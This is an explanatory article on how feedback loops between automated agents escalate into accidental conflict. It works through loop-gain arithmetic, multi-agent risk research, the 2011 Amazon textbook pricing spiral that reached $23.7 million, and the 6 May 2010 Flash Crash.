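# Runaway feedback loops between automated agents as accidental conflict

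## How automated agents can escalate without anyone intending it

Automated agents that react to one another can drive a price, a dispute or a cost far beyond what their owners wanted. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon listed a biology textbook at $23.7 million, and on 6 May 2010 automated trading contributed to a sudden crash of the US stock market. Nobody told the programs to produce either result. Researchers who study more capable AI systems often cite such episodes as warnings, but they disagree about what the episodes show, partly because they define "agent" and "conflict" differently.

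### Agents and feedback loops

An automated agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. The standard textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. That includes a script that reads a rival's price every morning and then changes its owner's price. It also includes a language-model agent, in which a language model (a program trained to produce text) runs in a loop with tools, so that it plans, acts, observes the result and continues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, counts chess engines and rule-based automation as agents too, because they run the same kind of loop. Some writers reserve the word for more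 autonomous and goal-directed systems, though the border is hard to draw.

Automated agents need autonomy, but not intelligence, to cause a runaway price. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without its user, and capability as how well it performs on tests. A one-line pricing rule can run unsupervised for months, so it is highly autonomous but barely capable, while most of today's AI agents still depend on people at some point.

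Escalation also requires feedback. Åström and Murray (2006) use the term for two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. They warn that reasoning about cause and effect becomes circular, because the first system affects the second and the second affects the first, so one has to analyse the systems as a whole. Between automated agents, a feedback loop is a cycle in which each agent's action becomes input to another's next action, eventually affecting the first agent again, so asking which agent "started it" usually explains little.

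Many feedback loops are useful because they damp disturbances by opposing the change that triggers them. When a room gets too cold, a thermostat switches the heating on, then switches it off once the room has warmed up. The governor on an old steam engine worked in the same way. As the engine sped up, spinning balls swung outwards and closed the throttle, slowing the engine.

When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint noise, the amplifier makes the noise louder, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks up the louder version. Within a second or so, a howl fills the room, even though no one made a loud sound.

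Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. In a simple loop, the disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. After *n* trips at a gain of *g*, a disturbance of size *d* becomes *d* × *g*ⁿ. At a gain of 1.2, ten trips make it about six times as large and twenty trips about 38 times. At a gain of 0.8, ten trips shrink it to about a tenth. A disturbance that dies out can still do damage if its effects accumulate. Their total comes to *d* / (1 − *g*), so a gain of 0.95 turns a small shock into one twenty times as large before it settles.

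A runaway loop is a feedback loop that keeps growing until a built-in limit or something outside it stops it. The howl of audio feedback, for example, grows until the amplifier reaches full power, when the loop's gain drops to exactly 1 and the noise holds steady, or until somebody unplugs the amplifier.

Damping loops can also go wrong if the reaction comes late or overshoots. A good thermostat turns the heating off slightly early because heat already in the pipes keeps warming the room. Otherwise, the temperature swings above and below its target. Åström and Murray list oscillation and "runaway behavior" among the drawbacks of badly applied feedback.

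With two agents, the gain of the loop is the product of their separate responses. Suppose one program reacts to any change in the other's behaviour with a change 1.5 times as large, and the second reacts with a change only 0.8 times as large. The product is 1.2, so the changes grow with each round. Yet the second program, tested alone, reduces changes, and its owner would find nothing to fix. If the first owner lowered 1.5 to 1.2, the product would fall to 0.96 and the escalation would fade. Either owner could end it with a small adjustment, but neither can tell from their own code that one is needed. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that failures in systems of many agents do not break down into failures of single agents, so testing agents one at a time can miss them.

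### Destabilising dynamics

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest account of how such loops fit among the risks of AI. It lists "destabilising dynamics" as one of seven risk factors, meaning conditions through which groups of agents can fail whatever the agents' exact incentives. Game theorists usually study where a group of agents will settle, but Hammond and colleagues ask how the group moves on the way there, if it settles at all. When the agents follow fixed rules, their actions and the state of the environment change over time. When they also learn, their strategies change too, and the system has many more ways to become unstable.

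Feedback loops are the best-known of these instabilities, but learning agents can also fall into cycles. Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but several agents using it together can keep adapting to one another without ever settling. Some systems of learning agents are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to quite different histories. In some models, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents rises. In others, a small outside change, such as the arrival of one new agent, abruptly changes the behaviour of the whole group.

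Hammond and colleagues point out that most of this evidence comes from small abstract games and simple learning programs. In early 2025, they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems. But they cite a 2023 demonstration with large models, in which Stanislav Fort connected a model that describes pictures to a model that draws them, so that each model's output became the other's input. Depending on the starting input, the results either stayed stable or drifted away.

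On their account, speed distinguishes a flash crash from slower feedback loops such as an arms race between states or the collapse of an ecosystem. A gain of 1.2 multiplies a disturbance tenfold in 13 trips around the loop, however long a trip takes. If two shops' programs each check prices once a day, the owners have nearly two weeks to notice, but they would have only 1.3 seconds if a trip took a tenth of a second. Competition pushes trading firms towards shorter trips because a slow program loses money to a fast one, so the people in charge of the programs end up too slow to step in.

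### Conflict in a broad sense and a narrow one

In an escalation, each side answers the other's moves with larger ones. People escalate on purpose, but also by misjudging what the other side will treat as serious. In 1950, the advance of UN forces into North Korea brought China into the war, a possibility American officials had dismissed.

The essay *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that incidents can escalate a crisis, but that few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair warning against seeing accidents everywhere. It is less clear how far the argument applies to software, because automated agents skip the authorisation step.

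Whether two programs in a loop are in conflict depends on the definition. Hammond and colleagues use a deliberately broad one, which counts any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier. A setting is mixed-motive when the parties' goals partly overlap and partly clash, as in nearly all real dealings between people or firms. An outcome is off the Pareto frontier when someone could have done better without anyone else doing worse.

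Suppose two companies disagree over a $100 invoice and leave the matter to their claims programs. Each program answers every filing with a longer one, until each company has spent $1,000 on handling them. This is a conflict because both companies would have been better off splitting the $100 on the first day. If one company had paid in full, the result might have been unfair, but it would not count as a conflict because it would lie on the Pareto frontier, where neither company can do better without the other doing worse.

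The definition oddly covers an overfished lake, even when the fishing crews have nothing against each other. It would also cover an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, if this leaves somebody needlessly worse off. Hammond and colleagues offer that example as plausible and low-stakes. Chess falls outside the definition because the players' goals are completely opposed, so no result could be improved for one without making it worse for the other. When agents share exactly the same goal and still get in each other's way, Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination.

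In everyday speech, "conflict" means that someone opposes someone else, as in a lawsuit or a war. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word more broadly than many people do. The difference matters for Wikipedia bots that undo one another's edits, because they may waste effort without anyone opposing anyone else.

Accidental conflict is an outcome that is worse for every party than another they could have reached, and that arises from reactions no party or owner meant to lead there. Like the broad sense of conflict, it does not require anyone to oppose anyone. It is stricter in requiring that every party end up worse off, though this makes little difference when the parties can pay each other, because they could always share the savings. The definition also depends on who counts as a party. A price war hurts both shops but benefits their customers, so it can be an accidental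 conflict only if the customers are not counted as parties. Pricing programs that learn to collude on high prices without being instructed to can serve their owners very well, and Reid and colleagues note that consumers then bear the cost. Such a loop may well be harmful, but it is not an accidental conflict among the sellers, because they benefit from it.

### Attacks, malfunctions and crowds

Several other kinds of trouble look much like accidental escalation from outside. In a deliberate attack, somebody wants the bad result, or at least wants something that requires it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a Sybil attack, in which a single party registers many false identities and has them vouch for one another. Accidental escalation lacks this intention, but the agents' actions may not reveal the difference. According to the same study, an agent on the open internet, where nobody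 vouches for a stranger's program, may have no way to tell an error-prone agent from a hostile one. Investigators may therefore need logs and the owners' accounts before they can call a conflict accidental.

A malfunction needs only one program, such as a simple agent that gets stuck repeating itself in the wrong environment. The natural way to distinguish this from a loop between agents is to remove the other agents and see whether the behaviour continues. If it does, it was not a loop between agents. Real cases can be mixed, because a careless rule in one program may be what raises the gain of a shared loop above 1.

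Crowd behavior is the hardest to distinguish from a feedback loop. Thousands of programs that sell on the same bad news can drive down a price without reacting to one another. Reid and colleagues call this "correlated decision-making at scale" and distinguish it from "substrate coupling", where agents affect one another through a shared environment. Their example shows how easily the first can become the second. An insurer cuts its price slightly, and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. At this point, the agents are only making the same decision separately. The insurer then responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents all switch to the next cheapest company, and that company raises its price too. The agents are now cycling between providers in response to price changes that their own switching causes.

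Similarity among agents can also strengthen any feedback loop that forms around them, because similar agents tend to act at the same time. Ten thousand customers leaving at once move a price far more than one customer leaving. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues worry about a future in which a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

Feedback loops also occur without software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers might cover AI agents, compares destabilising dynamics to bank runs and to the fire sales of 2008, when falling asset prices forced banks to sell, which pushed prices down further. Reid and colleagues think AI agents could make loops as fast and large as those in high-frequency trading possible in other settings.

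### Four views of what the cases show

People who accept most of the above still draw very different conclusions about more capable, goal-directed agents:

- Most "fights" between automated agents are not conflicts at all, because the programs are doing ordinary work that happens to collide.
- Better judgement would end such loops, because an agent that understood what its reactions were causing would stop.
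- Speed and mutual reaction will make the loops worse as agents become more capable.
- The rules of the venue, meaning the exchange, marketplace, wiki or other shared place where agents meet, decide the outcome, for instance through a circuit breaker that halts or slows activity automatically when it crosses a set limit.

Someone could hold two or three of these views at once, but they depend on questions of fact. One is whether the programs' goals really clashed in the known cases, and whether anyone lost much as a result. Another is whether an agent inside a loop can recognise it early enough to matter, and will then hold back even if its counterpart does not. A third is whether greater capability tends to lower loop gain, through better judgement, or raise it, through faster and closer reactions to other agents. If the venue is what matters, the same agents should behave quite differently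 under different rules, and a halt should end a runaway loop rather than postpone it.

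## Two pricing programs and a $23.7 million textbook

In the spring of 2011, a postdoc in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's classic work on how fruit flies develop. The book was out of print. Independent sellers had 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping. Most of what is known about the case comes from Eisen's blog post *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces the post.

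### What Eisen saw

Eisen first suspected a graduate student with too much free time. But both sellers looked genuine and fairly large. One had over 8,000 customer ratings from the past year and the other had over 125,000. The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 that day, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. A day later, both prices had climbed to nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day, the more expensive copy had risen again to $3,536,675.57.

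Eisen worked out the pattern from the ratio between the two prices. On the first day, the seller bordeebook was asking 1.270589 times as much as the other seller, profnath, and at the end of the second day the ratio was exactly the same. He kept reloading the page and soon found the rest of the pattern. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. The two prices stayed close for several hours, until bordeebook's rose to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

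This went on for another week. On 18 April 2011 bordeebook's copy reached $23,698,655.93. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody there had looked at it. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times $106.23, so its rule was still running.

So the reset changed the prices but left at least one of the rules unchanged. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. Applying the two original rules in turn, for any whole number of cycles, doesn't produce that figure from either reset price, so something else must also have been affecting the price by then.

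### How fast the price grew

If bordeebook's price is *q*, the first rule sets profnath's price at 0.9983*q*, and the second then sets bordeebook's at 1.270589 × 0.9983*q*, or about 1.2684*q*. This loop gain of about 1.2684 raised both prices by nearly 27% in each daily cycle. At that rate, a price doubles in about 2.9 cycles (ln 2 / ln 1.2684).

Eight successive cycles starting from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw on the second day give prices of roughly $4.5 million, $5.7 million, $7.2 million, $9.2 million, $11.6 million, $14.7 million, $18.7 million and $23.7 million. Before rounding, the last figure is within $50 of the actual peak. A match this close makes it very unlikely that a customer, a third seller, a person at either firm or anything else affected the prices. Counting back one cycle a day from the peak also dates the $3.5 million price to 10 April.

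Nobody recorded the price at which the climb began. If it began at $134.97, the price to which bordeebook's copy later fell back, it would have taken about 51 cycles to reach the peak, or seven weeks at one cycle a day. This is only an estimate, since the real starting price may have been different and the sellers may not always have updated once a day. Doubling the starting price would shorten the climb by only three cycles.

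Under the same assumptions, the more expensive copy would have cost about $1,460 after ten cycles and $15,700 after twenty. The price might not have stood out for the first week or so, since $700 is not astonishing for a scarce scientific book.

### When two pricing rules settle and when they run away

Most pricing rules are a little more general than these two, because they can add a fixed amount as well as multiply. Suppose one seller sets *p* = *aq* + *c* and the other then sets *q* = *bp* + *d*, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are all positive. Putting the first rule into the second shows what one full cycle does to *q*:

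new *q* = *ab* × old *q* + (*bc* + *d*)

A cycle leaves *q* unchanged only at the resting price, (*bc* + *d*) / (1 − *ab*). Each cycle multiplies the distance between the current price and this resting price by *ab*. If *ab* is below 1, the distance shrinks and the prices settle, wherever they started. If *ab* is above 1, the resting price is negative, so every actual price lies above it and keeps rising. If *ab* is exactly 1, there is no resting price, and *q* rises by the same amount every cycle.

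*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) gives a pair of pricing rules that settle at a stable price. Two shops stand a mile apart, and each one's most profitable price is half the other's price plus ½. All four constants are ½, so *ab* is ¼ and the resting price is 1. If the second shop starts far too high, at 9, the first responds with 5 and the second drops to 3. The next two rounds bring the prices to 2 and 1.5, then to 1.25 and 1.125, so three rounds remove nearly all of the error.

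Prices run away if one seller charges 90% of the rival's price plus $1 and the other charges 130% of the first seller's price plus $1, which makes *ab* 1.17. From $10, the second seller's price rises to $14, then $18.68, then $24.16, and after twenty cycles it is about $530. Cutting the 130% to 110% lowers *ab* to 0.99, and prices then stabilize, but the second seller's settles at $210. A pair of rules just under the threshold can be stable and still settle at a price very far from what anyone would have chosen.

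The two rules for the fly book had no fixed amounts, so each full round of repricing multiplied the prices by *ab*, which was well above 1. Bringing *ab* below 1 by changing one multiplier would have required bordeebook to cut its markup from 27% to less than 0.18%, or profnath to undercut by more than 21% instead of 0.17%. Neither seller would have wanted to sell on those terms.

A price ceiling works differently, because it leaves the pricing rules unchanged until a price reaches it. Suppose bordeebook had told its program never to go above $1,000. Its price, starting from $134.97, would have reached the ceiling in the ninth cycle and stayed there, with profnath's at $998.30. A ceiling on either side is enough, because the loop stops once one price no longer responds to the other. However, the ceiling would not have brought the price back down.

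How a program responds to reaching its price limit also matters. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment modelled on commercial tools, in which sellers chose whether a price that overshot the maximum should stop at the maximum, stay where it was or drop to the minimum. With rules like those for the fly book, the last option would make the price repeatedly climb to the maximum and drop to the minimum.

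Crooked Timber's *some restrictions apply* (2011), a blog thread, may show an automated price reaching a ceiling. Two Amazon sellers had listed used copies of an art book at $999.99 and $999.98, and one of them was also offering the book new for $63.50. A reader guessed that one seller's pricing rule had reached a cap at $999.99 and that the other's rule had set its price a cent lower. Another reader thought $999.99 was a default setting.

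### Why each rule made sense alone

A seller with a copy to sell wants to be the cheapest, but only slightly. The rule that profnath used was to multiply its rival's price by 0.9983, which turns $10.00 into $9.98. This would have worked well against a rival whose price didn't change.

Bordeebook's reason for always charging 27% more than the only other new copy is harder to explain. Eisen's preferred guess is that bordeebook did not have the book, but had seen someone else's listing and posted its own, relying on its much better feedback record to attract a buyer. If an order came in, it would have bought profnath's copy and sent that on, so its price had to cover profnath's price and leave a margin.

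The practice was fairly common. One reader in the Crooked Timber thread, who had bought and sold books online for years, described sellers who listed books they did not own and tried to buy them only after a customer had ordered. If Eisen is right about bordeebook, its rule was a sensible way to keep up with its costs, but its cost was profnath's price, which depended on bordeebook's own price from the day before.

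Gregory (2011), a rare-book dealer, has a different explanation in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*. Gregory wrote that inexperienced sellers who know nothing about a book price it either slightly below the competition, to look like a bargain, or slightly above, to suggest a better copy or a better class of bookseller. Programs then apply both shortcuts to thousands of titles. On this account, bordeebook could have had the book in stock all along.

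Popescu's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce* partly supports the idea that both kinds of rule are reasonable. In Popescu's model, a seller with poorer ratings can do well by pricing a set percentage below its competitor. A better-rated seller can start from the lowest amount it would accept and add a percentage of the competitor's price. With well-chosen numbers, these rules help the market settle, and sellers who use them do about as well as those with more elaborate methods. In the terms used above, the second rule is *q* = *bp* + *d*, and it is safe as long as *b* is small enough.

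So it is hard to say which program was at fault. Eisen blamed the lack of a "sanity check" on the prices, and Popescu blamed the lack of upper and lower limits. Either safeguard would have stopped the spiral.

### Who lost anything

CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) called the episode a robot price war. Unlike in an ordinary price war, the prices went up, and there is no sign that anyone bought anything.

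The losses were probably tiny. If profnath had a copy, it missed any chance to sell it for about $100 during those weeks. If bordeebook was a middleman, it missed a margin of perhaps $30. Amazon missed its commission. The one possible customer we know of was Eisen's postdoc, who was looking for the book, but the lab could have bought a used copy for $35.54.

The fly book counts as an accidental conflict only if a sale would otherwise have taken place, and even then the loss was only the profit on one textbook. Brown and MacKay remark in a footnote that the spiral "was not an equilibrium", meaning that at least one seller could have done better by changing its rule. Leaving the rules running cost so little that neither seller had much reason to check them.

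The same kind of software can do far more damage when it drives prices down, because customers ignore wildly overpriced items but rush to buy underpriced ones. Popescu describes a case from December 2014, in which a pricing program kept setting its users' prices slightly below those of their competitors. With nobody watching, some items sold for as little as one cent, and some sellers lost their entire stock within an hour.

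### Ordinary repricing on Amazon

The fly book's price was a highly unusual result of a common practice. A 2017 European Commission report, cited by Hillenbrand and colleagues, found that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used software to set their own. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) shows that the products on sale today range from fixed rules to self-learning AI, but fixed rules are still far more common in online retail.

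Pricing programs usually push prices down. Gregory observed that competition drives most used-book prices down, often to a penny, and the seller makes money on shipping. Musolff (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that across a large set of online listings, sellers who began using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

Repricing companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. This works because a program set to stay just below a rival's price will also follow that price up. Popescu describes how a seller might use this against a competitor whose program updates at six each morning. The seller keeps its price high overnight, when few people are shopping, and waits for the competitor's program to match it. The seller then sets its price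 just below the competitor's, leaving both prices well above where they had been.

Musolff found that resetting pays. When a seller adopted it in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Prices in such markets cycle, jumping and then slowly falling, and in Musolff's model the average price over a cycle is the price a monopolist would charge. Such cycles were still fairly rare in the data.

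Prices can rise even without a trick of this kind. In the earlier example of two shops a mile apart, each shop's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's. When both choose their prices at the same moment, each charges 1 and earns 1. If the first shop instead has to set its price for the week, and the second has software that responds with its most profitable price, the first shop has less reason to cut its price because it knows the second will cut in return. Its best price becomes 1.5, the second shop responds with 1.25, and they earn about 1.13 and 1.56. Both shops earn more without any agreement between them, and their customers pay higher prices.

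Brown and MacKay found a pattern that fits this in hourly price data for allergy drugs at five large online retailers. For the same products, the retailer that updated its prices daily charged about 10% more than the one with the most flexible pricing, and the two that updated weekly charged about 30% more. Other differences between the retailers could explain part of that gap. Using a model fitted to the data, Brown and MacKay estimated that competition between pricing programs had raised average prices by 5.2%.

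The experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues suggests that the design of the software can matter as much as its speed. Participants built rules on a dashboard, and each pair of rules then competed for 50 rounds at prices from 2 to 10, with the cheaper seller making the sale. Ready-made strategies, advice from a language model and warnings about price wars mostly led to higher market prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a tit-for-tat rule, which answers the rival in kind. Participants chose higher starting prices and more lenient rules, and on average prices then stayed roughly level for the rest of the game. Prices did not spiral, and the ceiling of 10 would have kept any upward spiral small.

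In all of this research, sellers earn more because prices settle or cycle within a range that customers will still pay. That is hardly an accident. A seller who uses resetting intends its rivals to follow, and hopes they use an undercutting rule like profnath's. But a resetting program has a top price chosen with buyers in mind, whereas bordeebook's program kept adding 27% to profnath's latest price, with no upper limit.

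## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, people and firms traded at the prices their programs produced, whereas nobody had bought the $23.7 million textbook. US share prices had already fallen that day when, shortly after half past two, the market dropped several per cent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 1,000 points, or 9%, on the day, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). CME Group owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the fall seems to have begun.

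The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, in September 2010. Its description of the futures market drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues published in final form in 2017. All four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the two works are not independent evidence where they agree.

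### The order

An E-mini is a futures contract, traded only electronically, whose value is $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. No shares change hands. If someone sells a contract with the index at 1,100 and the index falls to 1,000, the seller gains $5,000 in cash and the buyer loses the same amount. A fund that owns a lot of shares can protect itself against a fall by selling E-minis, which is quicker than selling the shares. The E-mini made up 78% of trading in US stock index futures, according to the CFTC, and news about the market as a whole tends to move its price first.

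At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took.

Selling a fixed share of volume is a common way to keep a large order from moving the price. A busy market can usually absorb more selling than a quiet one, so the program sells faster when volume rises and slower when it falls. This only works if volume is a good measure of how many people want to buy. On 6 May, the company sold 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. The joint report notes that on an earlier occasion it had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time.

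Violence had broken out in Athens the day before over the Greek debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m., shortly before the crash, the Dow was already down about 2.5%. According to the joint report, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk by more than half since the morning.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

Several kinds of trader bought the first contracts. Some were investors who wanted to hold them, and others were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. A third group, cross-market arbitrageurs, bought E-minis while selling something that tracked the same index, such as the SPY fund or a basket of the shares themselves, to profit from small price differences between the two. They had no view on where the market was going, but their trades spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

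By about 2:41 the high-frequency traders had built up roughly 3,300 contracts, close to the most they ever held. Then, over the next few minutes, they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, competing with the mutual fund's program, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.

With few other buyers, high-frequency traders increasingly sold to one another, which the joint report calls a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of everything traded in those 14 seconds, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before because they were trading the same contracts back and forth. A program that measured demand by volume, however, counted each of these trades as a sign that the market could take more selling.

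Meanwhile, buyers were leaving because many trading firms had set their systems to pause if prices moved too far. The pauses let someone check whether the data were wrong or the firm's losses were getting too large. Each pause was sensible for the firm but left fewer buyers for the next seller. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, under 1% of the number that morning. The mutual fund's program, at its average pace so far, would have sold that many in about 24 seconds. The price had fallen another 1.7% in 15 seconds, to 1,056.

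### The halt and the recovery

At that moment an automatic safeguard, which the exchange calls Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It exists because of stop orders, which instruct an exchange to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. If buyers are scarce, one of these sales can push the price low enough to trigger the next, and so on. Stop Logic halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points.

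During the pause, traders could enter, change or withdraw orders, but no trades could take place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning, and the price steadied. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated in a 2014 draft that the price had fallen 5.1% in the 13 minutes after 2:32 and rose 6.4% in the next 23. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing fits that explanation, but a single case cannot establish that the price would have kept falling without the pause.

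The mutual fund's program kept selling throughout. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 while the price was rising.

Many individual stocks had not yet reached their lowest point. Firms that normally bought them had paused or cut back, so there were almost no buyers for the automatic sell orders coming from small investors. Some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", offers to buy at about a cent that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Accenture, a consulting company worth tens of billions of dollars, briefly traded at one cent. Procter & Gamble and 3M also fell sharply, while a few other stocks traded at $100,000.

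Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level, and most shares had returned to ordinary prices.

The 60% line was arbitrary. An investor who sold at 55% below the earlier price had no claim, while one who sold at 65% below got the shares back. In either case, the buyer gained whatever the seller lost, so the crash does not obviously fit the definition of an accidental conflict, in which every party ends up worse off. It fits better if the parties are whole groups of traders who must keep using the same market and who all suffer when they cannot trust its prices. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues thought that such events shake confidence for a while but probably do little lasting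 harm to the functions markets serve.

### The suspected loop in numbers

The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identified a feedback loop in the official account. The program's first sales raised trading volume, which made it sell faster.

The arithmetic can be worked through with invented numbers. This is an illustration, because nobody has measured the loop on the day. Suppose each contract that the program sells sets off *m* further trades in the next minute, as traders pass it on. The program responds by selling 9% of that extra volume, or 0.09*m* contracts. Its loop gain is therefore 0.09*m*, which passes 1 when *m* is more than about 11. (The original sale counts towards volume too, which brings the threshold nearer to 10.)

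Suppose something makes the program sell an extra 1,000 contracts. If *m* is 5, the gain is 0.45, and the following rounds add about 450, 200 and 90 contracts, for an eventual total of about 1,800. If *m* is 15, the gain is 1.35, and the rounds grow to 1,350, then 1,820, then 2,460. After about eleven rounds, counting the first burst, the extra sales alone would reach 75,000 contracts, the size of the whole order, and the loop would end because the program would have nothing left to sell.

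A gain above 1 is hard to reach because a program that sells 9% of the volume has only about ten other contracts trading for each of its own. When volume is steady, the gain can reach 1 only if nearly all of those ten trade in reaction to the program. If half of them do, *m* is about 5 and the loop less than doubles a disturbance. A smaller share is enough when volume is climbing steeply, as it was at about 2:45, so the loop may have run away for a minute or two. For most of the afternoon, it more likely amplified the selling without running away.

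It is well established that higher trading volume made the program sell faster. Over the previous three days, about 99 contracts had traded each second. At that pace, a program selling 9% of volume would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken about two hours and twenty minutes to complete the order. It took about 20 minutes. It is much less clear how much of the extra volume came from reactions to the program, since frightened investors with no connection to it were also trading heavily.

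*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) estimated a statistical measure similar to loop gain for this market, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes on every day from 1998 to 2010. This "branching ratio" is roughly the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. The ratio rose over those years, and growth in trading does not account for the rise. By 2010, a good deal of market activity was apparently a response to other market activity. But the ratio combines everyone's reactions, so it cannot isolate the part that went through one selling program.

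The volume loop also leaves out price. Faster selling does not lower a price much if there are plenty of buyers. A second loop probably contributed more to the crash on 6 May. Falling prices pushed firms to their risk limits, so they sold or stopped buying, and each further sale then moved the price more than the last.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people immediately blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues were able to check this with unusually good data, which covered every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and identified the accounts on both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts that traded a lot but never held much for long as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of those as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts did 34% of all trading in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

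The selling was too large for the intermediaries to absorb. While the price was falling, investors sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought, but the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time. The program's 35,000 contracts were about equal to the imbalance, so without that order, and if nothing else had changed, investors' buying and selling would have roughly balanced.

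Kirilenko and colleagues then compared high-frequency traders' holdings with the price, second by second, to test whether these traders had changed their behaviour. They found no significant change while the price was falling. The slower intermediaries, whom the study calls market makers, did change their behaviour.

Even the fast traders' normal behaviour can do some harm, however. Suppose the highest price any buyer is offering is 1,100, and buyers want only 100 more contracts at that price. A fast program that predicts these offers will run out sells to the last buyers, then offers to buy at the next price down. In the days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop. At the new, lower price, their share was only 15%. They did much the same on 6 May.

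When fast traders race to take the last offers at a price in a calm market, they bring the next price change forward by a few milliseconds. Kirilenko and colleagues argued in their 2014 draft that this behavior is more dangerous when nearly everyone is selling. Offers to buy run out sooner, so fast traders hurry to sell to the last remaining buyers, which makes the offers run out sooner still. Slower dealers, who keep buying just before the price falls, then have more reason to leave the market.

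Kirilenko and colleagues became more cautious over time about the role of high-frequency traders. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 draft, they wrote that the traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it. In the published version, they avoid causal claims because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. They still report that high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, as the price fell further. These sales were only 6% of the imbalance, but they came when hardly any buyers were left.

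High-frequency traders could have contributed to the crash even if their behaviour did not change, because a program that reacts as it always has can become part of a runaway loop when others begin to react differently. Simulations give some support to the idea that both these traders and the large sell order mattered. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) reports that, in earlier simulations, the fall was much smaller with either fewer high-frequency traders or a smaller sell order.

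On this evidence, a real shortage of buyers explains a large part of the fall in the E-mini, and automated traders' reactions to one another explain why it became so steep at the end. Nobody has reliably measured how much each contributed.

### Was one order to blame?

The day after the joint report came out, CME Group disputed the importance of the mutual fund's order. The order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May, and the fund sold more than half of them while the market was rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the order made up less than 5% of sales. CME Group blamed bad news from Europe and a general shortage of buyers, and described the order as a legitimate hedge that the fund had entered in small pieces.

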